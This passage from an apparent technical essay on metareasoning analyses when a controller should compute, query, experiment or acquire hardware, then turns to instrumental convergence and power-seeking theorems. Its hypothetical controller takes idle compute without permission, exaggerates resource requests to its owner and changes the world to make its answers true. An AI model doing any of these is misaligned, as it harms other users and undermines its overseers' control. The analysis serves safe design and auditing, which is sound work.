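Suppose a clinic has a standard treatment worth 0.5 to each patient. A new treatment is worth 1 to every patient if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the clinic estimates a 0.3 chance that it works. One trial, real or simulated, would show whether it works.

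Simulating a trial reduces the clinic's utility by 0.1. The clinic then gives the patient whichever treatment is better, which is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. Subtracting the 0.1 leaves 0.55, so the clinic should simulate even if it will treat only this one patient.

In a real trial, a patient takes the new treatment, which is worth 0.3 to the patient on average, 0.2 less than the standard treatment. Each later patient gains 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15 from what the clinic learns. The total gain exceeds the loss only if there are at least two later patients.

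Now suppose that the new treatment does serious harm when it fails, so a failure is worth −2. This makes the simulated trial no worse than before, because the clinic would never use a treatment that failed in simulation. The real trial is now worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−2) = −1.1 to the patient who takes part, which is 1.6 less than the standard treatment.

| Value of the new treatment if it fails | Cost of a simulated trial | Cost of a real trial | Later patients needed to justify the real trial |
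|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| −2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 11 |

Hay and colleagues distinguish metareasoning from bandit problems on the same grounds. Real and simulated trials call for different policies even when they yield identical information. A controller can safely simulate its worst options, but it should try an option for real only if the result would be tolerable and enough later decisions would benefit from the information.

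Simulation also has a limit, since it can only reveal what the model already implies. Liu and colleagues mention an example from Tom Zahavy in which an agent cuts the cable of a simulated elevator to see what happens. Doing that to a real elevator could kill someone. But if the simulator has the physics of falling wrong, the agent won't learn how a real elevator behaves.

### Older theories of acting in order to learn

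Control engineers were working on this problem by around 1960. Feldbaum observed then that the controller of an uncertain process must both steer the process towards its target and disturb the process to find out how it responds, as Corva (2026) recounts in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. Feldbaum called this dual control.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show how the two jobs conflict in a very small system. A controller wants to bring a quantity x to zero by applying a control u:

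next x = a × x + b × u + noise

It knows a but not b, the strength of its own control. Its belief about b has mean μ and variance σ². If it minimises the expected cost of the next step alone, it applies

u = −aμx / (U + σ² + μ²)

where U is the price of control effort. The less certain the controller is about b, the more weakly it acts. After it sees the result, its variance becomes

σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q)

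where Q is the variance of the noise. If u is close to zero, the variance hardly moves.

For example, let x, a, μ, U and Q all equal 1, and let σ² be 98. The formula gives u = −0.01, which only reduces the variance to about 97. A controller that treated its estimate of b as exact would apply u = −0.5. This would bring the variance below 4, but only by accident, and it would risk a large overshoot. The cautious controller's uncertainty about b keeps its action small, and such a small action does little to reduce that uncertainty. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

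The cautious rule is optimal when only the next step counts. Klenske and Hennig work out a two-step case in which the best first control is nonzero, either positive or negative, so the controller disturbs the system on purpose. Probing helps only if at least one later decision can use the result. The controller in the two-answer example meets this condition because it answers after its experiment. For longer horizons, exact solutions are nearly always infeasible, and engineers use approximations such as adding small test signals to the control. Klenske and Hennig add that the problem is hardest in a single, continuing run, where nobody can reset the system to a known state after a bad probe.

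An action can change the world without being informative, and the control literature has a test for this. Bar-Shalom and Tse say that a control has a dual effect if it influences how uncertain the controller will be after its observations. Corva gives the example of a sensor that gets noisier with distance, with noise variance 1 + x² at position x. A reading provides about 0.55 nats of information at position 0 (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and about 0.17 at position 2, so where the controller goes affects how much it learns. If the noise were the same everywhere, both positions would provide the same amount of information, and the controller could ignore information when deciding where to go.

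Statisticians approached the problem through the design of experiments. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed rating an experiment by how much it would reduce uncertainty on average, which is also what Corva's figures measure. This measure suits a scientist who doesn't yet know how the result will be used, but it leaves out how much a right answer is worth, which matters to a controller with a decision to make. A decisive test between two equally likely answers always yields one bit. That bit is worth up to 0.5 to the controller if a right answer is worth 1, but no more than 0.05 if a right answer is worth 0.1.

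### The two-answer example with an experiment

Suppose there is now a 0.4 chance that no computation can settle the question. If the question can be settled, each computation reveals the right answer with probability 0.5, as before. Each computation still lowers utility by 0.1 in either case. The controller can't distinguish the two kinds of question in advance, but each failed computation makes it more likely that computing is useless.

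Let p be the probability that computing can settle the question. One computation succeeds with probability p/2, and success raises the value of the answer from 0.5 to 1. The expected gain is therefore p/4 − 0.1, which is positive only if p is above 0.4.

- At the start, p is 0.6 and the gain is 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, so the controller computes.
- After one failure, p is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43. The gain is about 0.007, so the controller computes again.
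- After two failures, p is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.4), or about 0.27. The gain is about −0.032, so the controller stops and guesses.

The first computation fails with probability 0.7, so the whole policy is worth 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.007 = 0.555. The myopic policy, which looks only one step ahead, loses no value here. More failures can only lower p, and Hay and colleagues prove that if the myopic policy would stop now and in every state that could follow, the optimal policy stops too.

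Suppose the controller can also run an experiment that settles the question for certain but lowers the payoff by 0.3. Experimenting at once is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Computing first would make the experiment unnecessary with probability 0.3, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. This is less than the 0.1 that the computation takes off the payoff, so the controller should experiment at once without computing.

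| Policy | Average number of computations | Chance of a right answer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At most one computation, then answer | 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| At most two | 1.7 | 0.725 | 0.555 |
| At most three | 2.25 | 0.7625 | 0.5375 |
| Compute once, then experiment if that fails | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Experiment at once | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

If the experiment costs between about 0.33 and 0.47, the best policy is to compute once and experiment if that fails. Between 0.47 and 0.5 the controller should compute twice first, and above 0.5 it should never experiment. Mixed policies like these did not help with the perfect outside source, but they can help here because a failed computation is evidence that the controller will need the experiment.

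### When the price leaves something out

The 0.3 is the experiment's cost to the controller. Suppose the experiment also interrupts a service that other people rely on, and that its full cost to everyone is 0.6. Its true worth is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is less than both the 0.5 for guessing at once and the 0.555 for computing at most twice. The 0.3 that the controller doesn't bear is an unpriced effect. Because of it, the controller always experiments, when it never would if it bore the full 0.6.

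The controller's records would not reveal the problem, because its answers are right and it scores exactly the 0.7 that it forecast. Overrating an outside source, by contrast, produces wrong answers, which anyone can detect by comparing forecasts with scores. The controller also passes the audit based on the value of perfect information, because the score deducts 0.3 for the experiment and the ceiling is 0.5. If the deduction included the interruption to the service, it would be 0.6, which is above the ceiling. More experience doesn't help, because the controller learns from a score that never includes the harm. Somebody has to look at the service and add the interruption to the deduction.

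The designer doesn't have to be exact. In this example, experimenting at once is better than the best policy without experiments until the full cost reaches 0.445, so the designer could overlook effects worth up to 0.145 and the experiment would still be better than none. The effort should therefore go into finding large omissions.

Some effects of an experiment can't be expressed as a cost. Liu and colleagues choose among epistemic actions with a rule that subtracts a single cost from the expected value of the later decision. They say this cost stands for several, and that privacy and safety may work better as constraints, which rule out an action however useful its result would be.

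### Agents that value information for its own sake

The controller's objective contains no reward for information as such, but researchers have also studied agents whose whole objective is information. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* introduces an agent whose goal is to explore its world completely instead of earning rewards. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter define the utility of one version of this agent as the drop in its uncertainty about which model of the world is true. They note that such an agent doesn't face the usual trade-off between exploring and exploiting, because it only explores.

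A serious reason for building such agents is that reward-maximising agents explore only as far as they expect exploration to increase their reward, so they may never discover a better course of action. A metareasoning controller deliberately accepts this weakness. Aslanides and colleagues report that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with unlimited computation, has it too and does not in general explore enough to approach the best possible performance.

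A knowledge-seeking agent's behavior depends heavily on how information is defined. If the agent gets utility from observations it could not predict, it would keep flipping a fair coin forever, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise does distract such agents. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, avoid this by counting only what the agent learns about how the world works, so a coin it already knows to be fair gives it no utility. They also show that their agent avoids actions that lead into traps it could not escape.

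But a trap is bad for this agent only because it ends learning. The agent's objective would not penalize an experiment that ruined a town's water supply but left the agent able to run more experiments.

The controller in the two-answer example stops once it knows the right answer, but a knowledge-seeking agent would go on to learn whatever else it could. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that agents with finite initial uncertainty have only a finite amount to learn, so their exploration eventually dies down. This limit is much looser than the value of perfect information. It depends on the agent's uncertainty about its entire environment, not on the stakes of any particular decision.

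Reward-seeking agents can run into similar trouble if their designers demand too much exploration. Cohen and colleagues consider agents that are certain to perform optimally in the long run, whichever computable environment they are in. Such an agent can never stop testing, because there might always be a better course of action it hasn't tried. If each test carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent, 100 tests carry a risk of about 63%, and 500 carry a risk above 99%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the agent will either be destroyed or reach a point where it can no longer be destroyed. For an agent in the real world, reaching that point would mean losing most of its abilities. The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-perfect reward forever.

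Their theorem doesn't cover a controller that faces one decision and stops when the next experiment costs more than it is worth. Their remedy is still useful to anyone designing one. They describe an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who picks actions on its behalf. Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor while deferring less and less. This is only as safe as the mentor's judgement. (A proposed system called the Scientist AI goes further and runs no experiments of its own.)

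Many designs fall in between and add a bonus for information to the task reward. Corva works in one such tradition, active inference, where the agent's objective adds expected information gain to progress towards preferred outcomes. A bonus can prevent the turn-off phenomenon, but it also rewards information unrelated to the task. If a designer adds 0.1 for every bit learned, the controller will run any experiment that yields a bit and carries a penalty of less than 0.1, whether or not the result bears on its answer.

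### Experiments that make an answer true

In the examples so far, experiments revealed a right answer that was already fixed. Some experiments can change the right answer. Suppose a controller has to predict whether a bank will run out of cash this week, and it can test this by withdrawing an enormous deposit. If the bank can't pay, the controller has its answer, but the withdrawal may have caused the shortage.

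Liu and colleagues warn that probing another agent or a group can alter the behaviour that the probe was meant to reveal. They treat this as a problem of interpreting evidence, and recommend reading the evidence together with the conditions that produced it. That would be enough for a controller designed only to find the truth, but the score in the two-answer example rewards a match between the answer and the world, which a controller can also achieve by changing the world.

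In the original version, computing until the question is settled is worth 0.8. If we add an action that subtracts 0.05 from the score and makes answer A true for certain, the controller takes it, answers A and scores 0.95. It never finds out which answer would have been right otherwise, and its score doesn't reflect this. The controller has a reason to influence the world whenever doing so lowers its score less than finding out the answer would.

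Even so, it won't pay more than 0.5 for influence here, which is the value of perfect information. The limit holds because both right answers are worth the same, so making one true is worth exactly as much as knowing which one is true. It fails once the controller does better under one answer than under the other. Suppose that answering A when A is true is worth 1, that answering B when B is true is worth only 0.6, that a wrong answer is still worth 0, and that A and B are equally likely:

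- With no further information, the controller answers A, which is worth 0.5.
- With perfect information, it gets 1 half the time and 0.6 half the time, or 0.8 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.3.
- If it can make A true, it gets 1 every time. Influence is therefore worth up to 0.5.

The controller will now give up more of its score to change the answer than it would ever give up to learn it. The gap is even clearer when it already assigns probability 1 to B, because further information is then worth nothing. Making A true would still raise its score from 0.6 to 1, so it will give up as much as 0.4 to do that.

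The upper bound that Hay and colleagues prove assumes that each option has a fixed utility, which computations reveal but never alter. Someone who knows all the utilities can do no better than to pick the largest. The proof doesn't cover actions that raise one of them. With such actions, the controller's spending is still limited by the difference between the best outcome it could bring about and the value of stopping now. That limit depends on what the controller can change, so it need not shrink as the controller learns more. The selection rule in *Before Agents Decide* also doesn't separate these actions from ones that only provide information. It credits an action with any rise in the expected value of the later decision, so it would count a change in the payoffs as better evidence.

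A designer can test whether a controller uses experiments to change the outcome by giving it questions it can already answer with certainty. If it values information only for improving its decision, it should run no experiments. If it still runs them, either its objective rewards information directly or it is using them to change the outcome. This test misses influence when all correct answers are worth the same, because the controller then influences the outcome only when doing so takes fewer resources than finding it out. To detect influence in that case, the designer has to compare the controller's answers with what would have happened if it had not intervened.

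## Adding requests for more hardware

Moving a controller to a faster processor shortens every later computation, and sometimes the new machine has enough memory to run computations that the old one couldn't. Unlike a query or an experiment, new hardware provides no evidence about the question the controller has to answer, so the controller's belief state stays the same.

The myopic policy never pays for hardware, because a new processor doesn't improve the answer until the controller uses it. To assign hardware any value, a controller has to look ahead to the computations it would run on it, and often to later decisions as well.

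### Compute as part of the state

A controller that can acquire compute needs two entries in its state besides the belief state b: its stock of compute k, and the number n of decisions still to come, including the current one. If c(k) is the cost of one computation with stock k, its options are:

- **Compute:** pay c(k) and update b. The stock and the number of decisions stay the same.
- **Acquire:** pay the price of the hardware and raise k. The belief state stays the same.
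- **Stop:** collect the expected utility of the best answer, then start the next question with the same k and with n reduced by one.

In the original metalevel decision process, k never changes, so it can be left out, and stopping ends the process. Here, the hardware carries over to the next question when the controller stops. The stopping problem therefore becomes an investment problem, in which the controller compares a payment now with savings over all later decisions.

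Several recent designs include a resource in the controller's state, but the resource can only decrease. In *PORA* (2026), the controller receives the history, the remaining budget and the number of decision rounds left, then chooses between a short and a long allowance for reasoning. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) similarly tracks the remaining tool calls and output tokens. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the controller receives a message each time it has used another tenth of its allowance, and an instruction to finish when it has used nine tenths. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz, 2021) describes the older problem of how to divide a given stock of computation between planning a solution and carrying it out.

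Little formal work seems to exist on metareasoning in which the controller can add to its computing hardware. *Network Offloading Policies for Cloud Robotics* (2019) comes fairly close. For each new input, its robot can reuse an earlier result, run its own model, or accept a penalty to use a more accurate model in the cloud. But each use of the cloud model covers only one input, and the robot never acquires faster hardware of its own.

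The closest match comes from research on cloud computing. *To Reserve or Not to Reserve* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2013) studies a customer who can pay an upfront fee to reserve a machine and then run it at a discount until the reservation expires. The state lists the active reservations by how long each will last. The paper gives equations for the cheapest plan and shows that solving them is impractical even for a customer who knows all future demand, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with reservation length.

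Metareasoning is already hard with a fixed amount of hardware. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that choosing a limited number of computations or information-gathering actions to determine the state of the world is PSPACE-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. A controller that can buy hardware faces a problem at least as hard, because fixed hardware is the special case in which more is too expensive to buy.

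### The fixed machine of bounded optimality

In Russell and Subramanian's theory of bounded optimality, the designer searches over programs for a given machine, so the theory does not account for acquiring hardware. They define an architecture M as a fixed interpreter that runs an agent's program one step at a time. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on M has a higher expected value in the environments the agent will face.

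The best program can depend heavily on the machine. In one example, an agent has three decision rules. The first takes 2 seconds and yields an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. If the deadline is 5 seconds, the best program runs the second rule. A machine 30% faster would add no value, because the third rule would still take about 5.4 seconds. A machine 40% faster would finish the third rule exactly on time and add 0.2 on every question. A controller that values each small upgrade separately could therefore reject them all.

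The theory uses faster machines as a standard of comparison. Russell and Subramanian call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, once environments are complex enough, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any program does on the original machine. The faster machine is hypothetical, and the program has no way to acquire it.

A designer could preserve the definition by treating M as the original computer and any purchased processors as part of the environment, to which the program sends jobs. The best program for M then makes the best purchases. But we can no longer infer much about how well the agent can perform from the limits of M, since most of its reasoning may take place on the purchased processors.

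### When the hardware pays for itself

Suppose that, in the two-answer example, hardware at a price of 1 cuts the cost of each computation from 0.1 to 0.02. The controller still needs two computations on average to find the answer, so the average cost of finding it falls from 0.2 to 0.04. This raises the average value of each decision by 0.16, from 0.8 to 0.96.

The controller should not buy the new machine for a single decision, because that would leave it with 0.96 − 1 = −0.04, compared with 0.8 from computing on the old machine and 0.5 from guessing. The new machine saves 0.16 per decision. That comes to 0.96 over six decisions, slightly less than the price, and 1.12 over seven, so the controller should buy if at least seven decisions count in its objective. It should buy before the first one, because it loses that saving on every decision it makes with the old machine.

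A controller may not know how many decisions it will face. If each decision is followed by another with probability g, the expected number is 1/(1 − g), and buying pays when

0.16 / (1 − g) > 1

which means that g must exceed 0.84. The same condition applies to a controller whose training weights each later decision by g times the one before. At g = 0.99, a common setting in reinforcement learning, the controller should pay up to 16 for this hardware, 100 times what it is worth for one decision.

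Sometimes the controller should wait even though buying now would yield a net gain. Suppose it is equally likely to face one decision or 21, and it finds out which after the first. Buying at once saves 0.16 per decision over an average of 11 decisions, for a net gain of 11 × 0.16 − 1 = 0.76. If it waits, it gives up the saving on the first decision but buys only if 20 more are coming. The net gain is then 0.5 × (20 × 0.16 − 1) = 1.1.

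If the controller doesn't know how much work is coming, it can use a rule based on what it has already spent. Wang, Li and Liang set the reservation fee at 1 and assume that a reservation cuts running costs to a fraction α, so the break-even point is 1/(1 − α) of spending at the undiscounted price. At Amazon's February 2013 prices, a reservation cost $69 and cut the hourly rate for a small machine from $0.08 to $0.039, so it paid for itself after about 1,680 hours, or 70 days of continuous use. In the two-answer example, α is 0.2, so the break-even point is 1.25. At 0.2 per decision, the controller reaches it after 6.25 decisions, the same figure as before.

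A controller that buys once its past spending reaches 1.25 never pays more than 2 − α = 1.8 times what it would have paid with perfect foresight. No deterministic rule can guarantee a lower ratio without information about the future. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024) describes a simpler choice between renting a machine by the day and buying one that costs nothing to run. Kodialam found a rule for this choice that guarantees a ratio of 2.

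Forecasts are of limited help. In *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for the Bahncard Problem*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2024) study the same choice for a German rail pass that discounts every ticket for a limited period. Under their rule, a traveller buys the pass only if both past spending and forecast spending reach the break-even point. With the example's numbers, the rule's guaranteed ratio is about 1.67 when forecasts are perfect and 5 when they can be arbitrarily wrong. The ratio has no upper limit if the traveller relies on the forecast alone, because they may buy a pass and then hardly travel. A controller that overestimates its future workload can waste money on hardware in the same way.

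These rules all take the workload as given, but a metareasoning controller chooses how much to compute, and it will choose more when computing is cheap. The table shows what the hardware is worth for questions of different difficulty:

| Chance that one computation reveals the answer | Value of a decision at 0.1 per computation | Value at 0.02 per computation | Gain | Hardware pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
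| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 7 decisions |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 4 decisions |
| 0.1 | 0.50 (guess) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 4 decisions |
| 0.02 | 0.50 (guess) | 0.50 (guess) | 0 | Never |

When the chance is 0.1, a controller on the old machine always guesses and spends nothing on computing. Under a rule based on past spending, it would never buy the new hardware, even though the hardware would pay for itself in four decisions. So the designer has to estimate how much the controller would compute on the new machine, which its records from the old one don't predict well.

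Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested in *Agent in a Bottle* whether language models can manage an investment like this, with software in place of hardware. They gave ten models files of 2.6 to 5.6 million items, each a small task such as judging how well a product matches a shopper's search, and a budget far too small to answer them one at a time. Each model could spend its budget building something cheaper to run, such as a small trained model or a program, and use that on the whole file. On the shopping task, Anthropic's Opus 5 spent about $26 and kept roughly 82% of the score it gets by answering directly. Answering every item directly would have cost an estimated $17,273, or about two thirds of a cent per item, so the investment broke even after some 4,000 of the 2.6 million items.

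In 31 of 60 runs, the model did worse than a fixed recipe that spent the same number of tokens on labelling examples for a small model. A model's skill at the task was also a poor guide to how well it invested tokens. GPT 5.6 Terra and Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 when they extracted product details directly, but what they built scored 0.405 and 0.154. The cost formula in these tests counts only tokens and leaves out the graphics processor that each model could use for up to ten hours.

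### How cheaper computing affects queries and experiments

More hardware reduces the value of any source that supplies finished answers. The highest price worth paying for a perfect source falls from 0.2 to 0.04, so a perfect source that charges 0.1 is no longer worth buying. A source that is right 95% of the time becomes worthless even if it is free, because the controller can now remove the remaining 5% chance of error for 0.04.

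Access to a good source also makes the hardware less valuable. If the controller already has a perfect source at 0.1, each decision is worth 0.9 without the hardware. The hardware adds only 0.06 per decision, so it doesn't pay for itself until the seventeenth. With a source at 0.05, it takes more than 100 decisions. Giving a controller cheap and reliable sources is therefore one way to weaken its reason to acquire compute.

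Acquiring hardware can also reduce the need for experiments. In the earlier version of the example, there was a 0.4 chance that no computation could settle the question, and the controller did best to run an experiment at once, with a penalty of 0.3. If new hardware lowers the penalty per computation to 0.02, the controller should compute up to four times and experiment only if all four computations fail, which happens 44% of the time. This raises the value of each decision from 0.70 to 0.81. If the experiment does harm that the penalty doesn't cover, the hardware cuts that expected harm by more than half. A designer who forbids the controller to acquire compute may therefore cause it to take more of the other outward actions.

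Data and compute complement each other when the data need processing. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) describes an agent that has to guess whether a bit is 0 or 1 from a series of noisy signals and loses a little utility for each signal it processes. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time and a correct guess is worth 1. If processing a signal uses up 0.1 of utility, the agent should read one signal and guess, for an expected net utility of 0.6. If added hardware lowers this loss to 0.02, the agent should read until one answer has three more signals in its favor than the other. That takes 6.4 signals on average and gives an expected net utility of 0.80.

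When the source also charges a fee, a signal is worth reading if the fee plus the processing cost is less than 0.2. The hardware therefore raises the highest fee worth paying from 0.1 to 0.18, which gives the controller reason to gather more data.

Halpern and Pass also give a case in which information is valuable only because it saves computation. A secret number lies in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits, and somebody offers the first 20. Those digits reveal nothing about the secret, so the ordinary formula gives them a value of zero. But they reduce the search from 2^40 combinations, about a trillion, to 2^20, about a million. Suppose we add a deadline of one minute. A machine that tries 1,000 combinations a second would need 17 minutes even with the 20 digits, and a machine that tries a million a second would need nearly 13 days without them. The fast machine with the digits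 needs about one second, so the agent should buy both or neither, because only the two together meet the deadline.

### The spending limit

Even with hardware included alongside computations and queries, an optimal controller's expected spending on one decision cannot exceed the value of perfect information. This is because the controller can still stop immediately, and reducing the resources needed to get information cannot make the final answer worth more than perfect information would. The limit holds as long as every action either provides information or reduces the resources needed to get it.

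In the two-answer example, the limit on total spending is 0.5, which covers computations, queries, experiments and hardware. Hardware priced at 1 therefore can't be worth buying for a single decision, however fast it is. The limit also holds when the cost of computing changes along the way. Once the controller owns the hardware, Hay and colleagues' bound on the number of computations rises from 5 to 25, but the spending limit stays at 0.5.

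An auditor can check whether a controller whose stated objective covers only one decision regularly pays 1 for hardware. If it does, it isn't optimising that objective. Its actual objective may include later decisions, or the hardware may have some use besides informing the decision, which could be as innocent as resale. A controller that can sell the processor afterwards for 0.9 pays only 0.1 in the end, so it does better to buy the processor even for one decision. The auditor should therefore count net spending.

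Each decision adds 0.5 to the limit, so a controller with seven decisions ahead could spend up to 3.5, and one with 1,000 could spend up to 500. If each decision leads to another with probability g, the limit is 0.5/(1 − g), which grows without bound as g approaches 1. An auditor who checks a long-running controller one decision at a time will also raise false alarms, because the whole price of the hardware is counted against the decision at which the controller bought it.

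The savings from cheaper computing also grow in proportion, and they don't depend on what the questions are about. Arguments for instrumental convergence start from this independence.

### Free compute at a short horizon

The spending limit covers only costs that appear in the controller's objective. Suppose the controller finds an idle processor on a shared network and nobody charges for it. Using it raises the value of the current decision from 0.8 to 0.96, so the controller takes it even if no later decision counts. Its expected spending is 0.04, far below the limit of 0.5. If taking the processor delays somebody else's work and causes a loss of 5, the controller's objective and expected spending stay the same.

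Shortening the horizon to a single decision therefore reduces the highest price the controller will accept to 0.16. This stops it from buying hardware at a price of 1, but it still has an incentive to acquire cheaper compute. Renting can easily cost less than 0.16, since a controller that rents a machine for one question doesn't pay for the machine's later use. The designer would need both a short horizon and a price that covers the real cost.

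The processor is also worth less if it arrives late. If it arrives after the controller has done one more computation on the old machine, half the time it is too late to be useful, and its value drops from 0.16 to 0.08. Each further step of delay halves the value again but never brings it to zero, so a controller with one decision to make would still accept free hardware that might arrive before the decision is made. Hardware that is certain to arrive afterwards is worth nothing to that controller, so the choice is a tie and the designer has to specify how to break it. Hay and colleagues break ties in favour of stopping.

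The same reasoning applies once the controller knows the answer. With a horizon of one, it then has no use for more compute and should not acquire even a free processor. If it keeps acquiring compute, its objective includes something beyond answering that question.

### Asking, buying and taking

A controller can get hardware by asking its owner, by buying it from a budget, or by taking it without leave. In the equations these are the same action at different prices. Suppose a request costs 0.01 in time and succeeds half the time, a purchase costs 1, and taking an idle machine costs nothing:

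| Way of getting the hardware | Gain with one decision | Gain with ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Buy | −0.84 | 0.60 |
| Take without leave | 0.16 | 1.60 |

The controller takes the machine in both cases. It has no preference for permission, because permission appears nowhere in its objective.

Asking for more hardware differs in that the owner decides, and can consider the electricity, the other users of the machine and anything else the controller's calculation leaves out. But if the controller is not charged for hardware that the owner grants, it will ask whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 16, even for a single decision that cannot justify the price. The owner needs to know how many decisions the hardware would serve and how much it would save on each, and the controller has an incentive to exaggerate both.

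Even an honest request for more hardware depends on a good forecast of how much the task will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five language models working on puzzles, searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each attempt and asked the same model, at every step, how much more it would need to finish. In all 20 pairings of model and task, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. During attempts that ended in failure, they still estimated a better than 70% chance of success after using 60% of the budget.

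An owner who relied on such forecasts would get requests that were too small, followed by more requests. Each could look reasonable on its own, since resources already used can't be recovered either way. Lin and colleagues also found the forecasts useful despite their bias. Stopping whenever a model declared its task impossible saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed attempts and lowered the success rate by at most 4.2 percentage points. But the models in these tests only made estimates and could not request more resources.

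A budget caps the controller's spending, but it makes the controller economical only if unspent money counts in its objective. Suppose the owner provides a budget of 2 for one decision and the objective contains only the chance of a right answer. On the old machine, the budget covers 20 computations, which would leave less than one chance in a million of a wrong answer. If the controller buys the hardware, the budget covers 50. The controller will buy it, because unspent money is worth nothing to it. The spending limit of 0.5 no longer applies, since its derivation assumes that the objective subtracts spending. The tests by Sonthalia and colleagues have this form, with a cap of 5 million tokens and no reward for using fewer.

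A controller that takes hardware without permission avoids both checks, an owner who can refuse and a seller who sets a price. The only deterrents are the effort of gaining access and any penalty the designer imposes if someone notices. If one theft in ten is detected, the penalty must exceed 1.6 to deter a controller with one decision left, and 16 to deter one with ten.

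## Deciding whether instrumental convergence arguments apply

Cheaper computing helps a controller with a wide range of questions. Researchers who worry about powerful AI systems similarly argue that resources help with a wide range of goals. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

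*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and usual wording. The thesis is that some means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals (goals an agent has for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a system can't be expected to acquire harmless goals simply by becoming intelligent. His argument that agents will try to survive assumes they have a goal that extends some way into the future.

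### Three claims in one thesis

Bostrom's wording moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these and adds a further claim that arguments about catastrophe need:

- **Goal Realization:** some means would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
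- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So something can help an agent achieve its goals (Goal Realization) without the agent pursuing it (Goal Pursuit). And most people who do pursue money stop far short of trying to rule the world. Showing that compute is useful to a controller establishes only Goal Realization.

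### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove something about what agents will do. They use a Markov decision process, the kind of model that also describes the controller, but leave the rewards open. An agent's power in a state s is then its average ability to collect reward from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

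The average is over possible reward functions. V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy would collect starting from s, with each step's reward weighted by γ times the previous step's weight. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently in a shutdown state gets only that state's reward, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state, and remain in whichever is better, has power 2/3. An agent with ten such states to choose from has power 10/11.

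These figures depend on the distribution the rewards are drawn from. If only the shutdown state can be rewarded, it has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most reward functions" in a way that doesn't depend on one distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states.

For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down or enter a room with two states and settle in either one. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them and a state in the room gets it in the other four, so entering the room is best in two thirds of the assignments.

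The general proof pairs reward functions. Suppose the options after going right include a relabelled copy of every option after going left. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes going right better. Each reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour right as favour left.

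When γ is zero, an optimal agent considers only the next state's reward. In Turner and colleagues' main example, if rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, going left and going right are then equally likely to be optimal, even though going right leaves more options open. Their most widely applicable theorems cover the opposite extreme, where agents maximise average reward over unlimited time. These agents tend not to end up in any particular state that they could stay in forever, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is usually such a state. In Pac-Man, most ways of reassigning rewards make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, including ways unrelated to the game's score.

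The discussion so far has not covered hardware. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, and note that AI designers try to choose good reward functions rather than drawing them at random.

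### A model with resources in it

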